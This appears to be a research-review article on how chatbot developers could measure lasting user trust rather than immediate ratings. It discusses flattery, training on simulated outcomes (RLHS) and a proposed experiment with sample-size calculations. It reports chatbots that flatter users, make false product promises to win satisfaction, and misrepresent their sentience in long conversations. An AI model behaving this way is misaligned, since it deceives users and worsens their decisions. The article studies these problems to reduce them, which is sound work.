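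Some users who disliked the flattery lost trust in the chatbot but kept using it. Besides those who rewrote their instructions or skipped the compliments, one user stopped discussing personal matters with AI, and the researchers describe others who kept it only for practical tasks. They had all corrected their opinion of the chatbot to some extent, but anyone who kept using it would still count as a returning customer. To detect the change, a company would have to look at what people used the chatbot for, such as whether someone who used to ask about their marriage now asks only about spreadsheets.

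## Choosing ratings that predict lasting trust

A company that wants to know whether people will still trust its chatbot in six months has several alternatives to immediate ratings. It can ask users again later, ask them once they know how the advice turned out, see whether they keep using the chatbot, see whether they switch when offered a different one, or measure how well they did at what they were trying to do. All of these take longer than collecting thumbs-up clicks, and none measures trust alone.

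### Asking again later

Websites and apps have had this problem for years. Their owners care about results over a quarter or a year, but typically test a change for three days to three months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities have learned about predicting long-term effects from short tests.

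The experts largely agreed that a change with good short-term effects is rarely harmful in the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the size of an effect is less stable. At Pinterest, a badge feature raised daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later.

On this evidence, we'd expect a flattering chatbot's early lead to shrink but not reverse. However, the experts said reversals were more common for changes to the quality of content, and flattery is arguably such a change. Facebook switched off some protections against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. The chatbot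 experiments lasted three and four weeks, so they could have ended before a similar reversal began.

Ratings can also change over time for reasons unrelated to the feature a company is testing. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some versions of the chatbot used personal information about the participant, and one didn't. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. A company that gave everyone the personalised version and compared Monday's ratings with Friday's could have mistaken the effect of repeated use for an effect of personalisation.

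A comparison group matters just as much for questions about advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed the chatbot's advice. On a five-point scale of how much better the advice had made them feel, they gave ratings about one point higher than people who hadn't followed it.

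The gap was just as large in the group that had talked about hobbies. Perhaps people feel better when they act on almost any suggestion, or perhaps those who like to say they followed advice also like to say it worked. Without the hobby group, the later ratings would have made the personal advice look much more useful than it was.

### Continued use and switching

Companies already record which users come back to a chatbot, and these records don't depend on what people say about themselves. But people come back for many reasons besides trust.

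*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) measured the sentiment in software developers' messages to an AI tool over four weeks and checked who returned in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who returned. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either a companion chatbot or word games for 21 days and asked four weeks later whether they had continued. Of the 14 who had continued with the chatbot for a time, six were still using it, and of the 40 who had continued with the word games, 26 were still playing. Trust in advice can't explain why those 26 kept playing, because word games don't give any.

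Attachment can also keep people talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the logs of people who used chatbots heavily, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn it romantic. Still, a company that treated long conversations as a sign of trust would count some of its most worrying ones as successes.

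In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used companion chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them at the follow-up, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who were sadder about parting from their chatbot were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. To distinguish trust in a chatbot's competence from attachment to it, a company could check whether returning users act on its advice, since attached users may come back only to talk.

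Offering people another chatbot is a stricter test because they then have to choose to stay. But if they try the alternative for only a few minutes, they are again choosing on first impressions, as they were when a majority picked the flattering chatbot in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Their usual chatbot may also have stored a lot of information about them, so switching means explaining everything again. A fairer test would give people several sessions with the alternative, let it use the same information, and have them choose between the two with no default. Even then, some will choose the faster chatbot or the one with the nicer app.

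### Outcomes and hindsight ratings

Task outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion. Evaluators can check whether a program runs or whether a television can play 3D films. These outcomes show whether a chatbot deserves trust, which may differ from whether people trust it. The programming students studied by Bo and colleagues did far worse with the more flattering chatbot but rated it about as highly as the other.

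Outcomes are also hard to score in personal matters. A company could count how many users make up with the person they quarrelled with, but a chatbot trained to raise that number might send people back to abusive partners.

A hindsight rating lets users decide for themselves what a good outcome is, once they know what happened. But developers can't wait months for each rating, and it would be wrong to let people suffer the consequences of bad advice just to get better training data. Liang and colleagues tried to solve both problems by simulating the consequences.

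### Training on simulated outcomes

Their method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. In the shopping version it works like this:

1. A simulated customer, played by a language model, asks the chatbot about three products whose features the customer can't see.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A second model, called the world model, simulates what the customer then discovers, such as whether the television has the required feature.
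4. The customer compares two such conversations, taking their outcomes into account, and picks the better one.
5. The researchers train the chatbot to produce more conversations like the preferred ones.

Ordinary training on immediate ratings leaves out step 3, so the customer has to guess how the purchase will turn out. Liang and colleagues call the value of a decision as the user predicts it the foresight value. The hindsight value uses the world model's prediction instead. In simplified form:

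foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ p(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "this television plays 3D films", and U(s) is how good the user's decision would be in that state. After the conversation, the user assigns s a probability of b(s), and the world model assigns it p(s). A chatbot can raise b(s) by making false promises, but not p(s), because the world model can make its prediction without access to what the chatbot said.

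Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1. The cheapest set has a 30% chance of having the required feature. If the chatbot falsely says that it definitely has the feature, the customer buys it and expects a value of 1. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the customer buys a dearer set that certainly has the feature, which is worth 0.6 after allowing for the price. Immediate ratings therefore favour the false promise, by 1 to 0.6. But with simulated outcomes the false promise is worth only

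0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4,

and training favours the honest answer.

The world model doesn't have to be very accurate. If it estimated the chance at 50%, the false promise would be worth 0, which is still less than 0.6. The false promise would be worth more than 0.6 only if the model estimated the chance at above 80%, and nothing the chatbot told the customer could raise the estimate that high.

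Liang and colleagues trained models on 10,000 simulated comparisons in each setting. As training on immediate ratings continued, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the true utility of their decisions fell. The table shows the final results for one model, Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| How the researchers trained the chatbot | Satisfaction | True utility |
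|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated outcomes, large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated outcomes, small world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, the chatbot earned almost perfect satisfaction, but customers did much worse than if they had bought nothing, which scores 0. The small world model, which was the same model as the chatbot, simulated outcomes less accurately, but most of the benefit remained. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same conflict between satisfaction and utility.

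A language model gave all these training ratings, so they don't show how real people would have rated the chatbots. The team's experiment with 200 shoppers is better evidence of that, and its results went in the same direction.

It's less clear that the method would reduce flattery. On the standard sycophancy test, where lower is better, training on simulated outcomes lowered a newer model's score only from 68.5% to 66.7%. The researchers had trained it solely on shopping, so this may be weak evidence about a version trained on personal advice. But training on personal advice would need a world model that could predict whether a friend will forgive the user. If that model had the usual tendency to favor the user, it might predict that the friend would forgive them whatever they did. The chatbot's answers couldn't make this bias worse, but training would still reward the chatbot for agreeing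 with it.

Liang and colleagues prove that ratings come closer to the ideal as the simulated period gets longer. Their formula multiplies the weight of each successive step by a factor γ. If a step is a week and γ is 0.9, the share of the total weight after week N is 0.9^(N+1). Stopping after week 4 would leave out 59% of the weight, and stopping after week 26 about 6%. Advice about a marriage may need a much longer simulation than advice about a television, for which a month may be enough.

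### What an ordinary preference model rewards

Developers rarely train chatbots on thumbs-up clicks alone, so a bias in those clicks may not reach the finished chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up to potentially distorting conversations with Claude more often than average. They also tested whether the same bias appeared in one of Anthropic's preference models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

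The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations that might lead a chatbot to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. They collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had Opus mark which were distorting. They then used the preference model to select the answer it rated highest from larger and larger sets. If the model had a bias, selecting from more answers should make it more visible.

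Suppose half of all answers are distorting and the model picks one of four. A model that avoided distorting answers whenever it could would pick one only if all four were distorting, or about 6% of the time. A model that picked a distorting answer whenever it could would do so about 94% of the time, and a model whose choices were unrelated to distortion would do so 50% of the time.

Anthropic's preference model behaved most like the indifferent one. Picking from more answers didn't reduce distorting answers, but it didn't substantially increase them either. That is better than the thumbs data might suggest, but it means this part of training did little to remove the problem.

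The test's grader was noisy, sometimes giving different marks to answers with no apparent difference. The test's definition of distortion is also debatable. If a user asked Claude to make a value judgement for them, a direct answer counted as distorting, but sending the user back to their own values did not. Some people who ask for an opinion want one and are entitled to it, so a good preference model might reasonably choose the direct answer sometimes. Sharma and colleagues recommend training that considers long-term outcomes for users, and suggest that chatbots could check in with people periodically.

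### When hindsight misleads

Later judgements aren't always better, because people tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the result was mostly luck. Suppose an apology has a 70% chance of saving a friendship and silence has a 50% chance. A chatbot that recommends apologising is giving good advice, but three in ten of the people who follow it will lose the friend anyway, and some will blame the chatbot.

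With enough randomly assigned users, this kind of luck averages out, since the group with the better advice will still save more friendships. But averaging doesn't help if some failures are easier to see than others. People who apologise and get rebuffed know what went wrong, while people who say nothing may never find out that an apology would have worked. The shopping experiment had the same problem. Only buyers learned anything new, so a chatbot that scared people away from good products would have received no angry hindsight ratings.

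People may also misremember what the chatbot said. Someone whose relationship has ended may remember the chatbot warning them, or pushing them into the breakup, when it did neither. Luettgau and colleagues caution that their participants may have misremembered whether they followed the advice, or given the answer that sounded better. Showing people the original conversation before they rate it would help with faulty memory, but would not stop them from giving the answer that sounds better.

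The most serious objection to relying only on hindsight ratings is that comfort may be worth having even if the advice was poor. A person who felt less miserable on a bad evening has gained something, and a low rating six weeks later doesn't undo it. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots produced a small, short-lived lift in mood of about 2.5 points out of 100. People who spent the month discussing emotional topics also ended it with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But a developer who used only hindsight ratings would ignore even a large lift in mood.

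A developer can ask users about comfort right after a conversation and about the advice later, without averaging the answers. Users know the same evening whether a conversation comforted them, and their memory of it blurs with time, but they usually can't tell that soon whether the advice was good.

A later rating of advice deserves more weight than an immediate one if the user has learned something relevant in the meantime. It helps if the chatbot made a definite claim that events can contradict, luck played little part in the result, and the user can reread what the chatbot said. If the user has learned nothing new, the later rating reflects the same opinion, but the user remembers the advice less well.

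### The missing study

The multi-week experiments left out the outcomes of the chatbots' advice, and the experiments that included them lasted a single session. A multi-week study that included outcomes could show whether repeated evidence of bad advice changes which chatbot people want.

Researchers would randomly assign each person to a flattering or a neutral chatbot and, separately, to an outcome or a no-outcome group. For four weeks, participants would discuss real decisions whose results they would know within days, such as how to ask a manager for time off. Each time, the chatbot would predict what would happen if the user went ahead.

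Everyone would keep a diary of events. At the end of each week, only people in the outcome group would see the chatbot's predictions next to what they had written. Both groups would experience the consequences of the advice, but the outcome group would get help connecting the two. The study should also include some practical problems with known answers, and the user's first idea should be right in about half of them. If it were always wrong, agreeing with the user would always be a mistake, and the study would exaggerate how quickly people turn against agreement.

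After the fourth week, everyone would use the other chatbot for several sessions and then choose one to keep. Neither would be the default, and people would be paid the same whichever they chose. The researchers would then stop paying people but leave the chatbots available for another month, and record who used them and for what.

Different findings would support different explanations. If the flattering chatbot's lead in trust shrank only in the outcome group, people would have learned from the outcomes. If it shrank equally in both groups, they might have grown bored with the flattery or recognised it from the replies. If people trusted the flattering chatbot less but still chose it, they probably wanted its company or comfort more than its advice. If trust in both chatbots fell by the same amount, people may have concluded only that AI makes mistakes.

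The researchers would have to exclude people in crisis and decisions that could do serious harm, so they would learn less about the decisions where flattery is most dangerous.

### How many people it would need

The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues found effects of about d = 0.2, so a new study should be able to detect effects that small. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

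n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With d = 0.2:

n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392,

or about 390 people per group. With the same dropout as in the three-week experiment (15.7% of those with a chatbot), the researchers would have to recruit 392 / 0.843, or about 465 per group.

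That would be enough to find out whether people prefer the flattering chatbot, but the study has a harder question to answer: whether revealing outcomes changes that preference. To answer it, researchers have to compare two differences:

(flattering − neutral, outcomes revealed) − (flattering − neutral, outcomes not revealed).

All four averages contain random error, so this figure has twice the variance of a simple difference between two groups. Detecting a change of 0.2 therefore takes twice as many people in each cell, or about 785 before allowing for dropout. The required number falls quickly as the change to be detected gets larger.

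| Smallest change to detect (d) | People per cell | Per cell with 15.7% dropout | Total to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 785 | 930 | 3,720 |
| 0.3 | 350 | 415 | 1,660 |
| 0.4 | 195 | 235 | 940 |

The largest version is ambitious but possible, since Kirk and colleagues recruited 3,534 people across two month-long trials. About the same number would be enough to detect an effect on the final choice between chatbots if revealing outcomes changed the flattering chatbot's lead by ten percentage points, for example by eliminating a lead of 60% to 50%.

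These numbers are for a single main measure and modest power. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to detect d = 0.3. The formula above gives about 175, but they wanted at least 90% power and adjusted for testing several outcomes. The new study would also have several outcomes, so its researchers should either choose one main measure in advance or recruit more people.

Dropout could bias the results, and recruiting more people wouldn't fix that. People who learn each week that a chatbot has misled them may be especially likely to quit. If the analysis left them out, the flattering chatbot's ratings would be too high because its most satisfied users would remain. The researchers should therefore ask those who leave for a final rating and their choice of chatbot, and pay them for answering.
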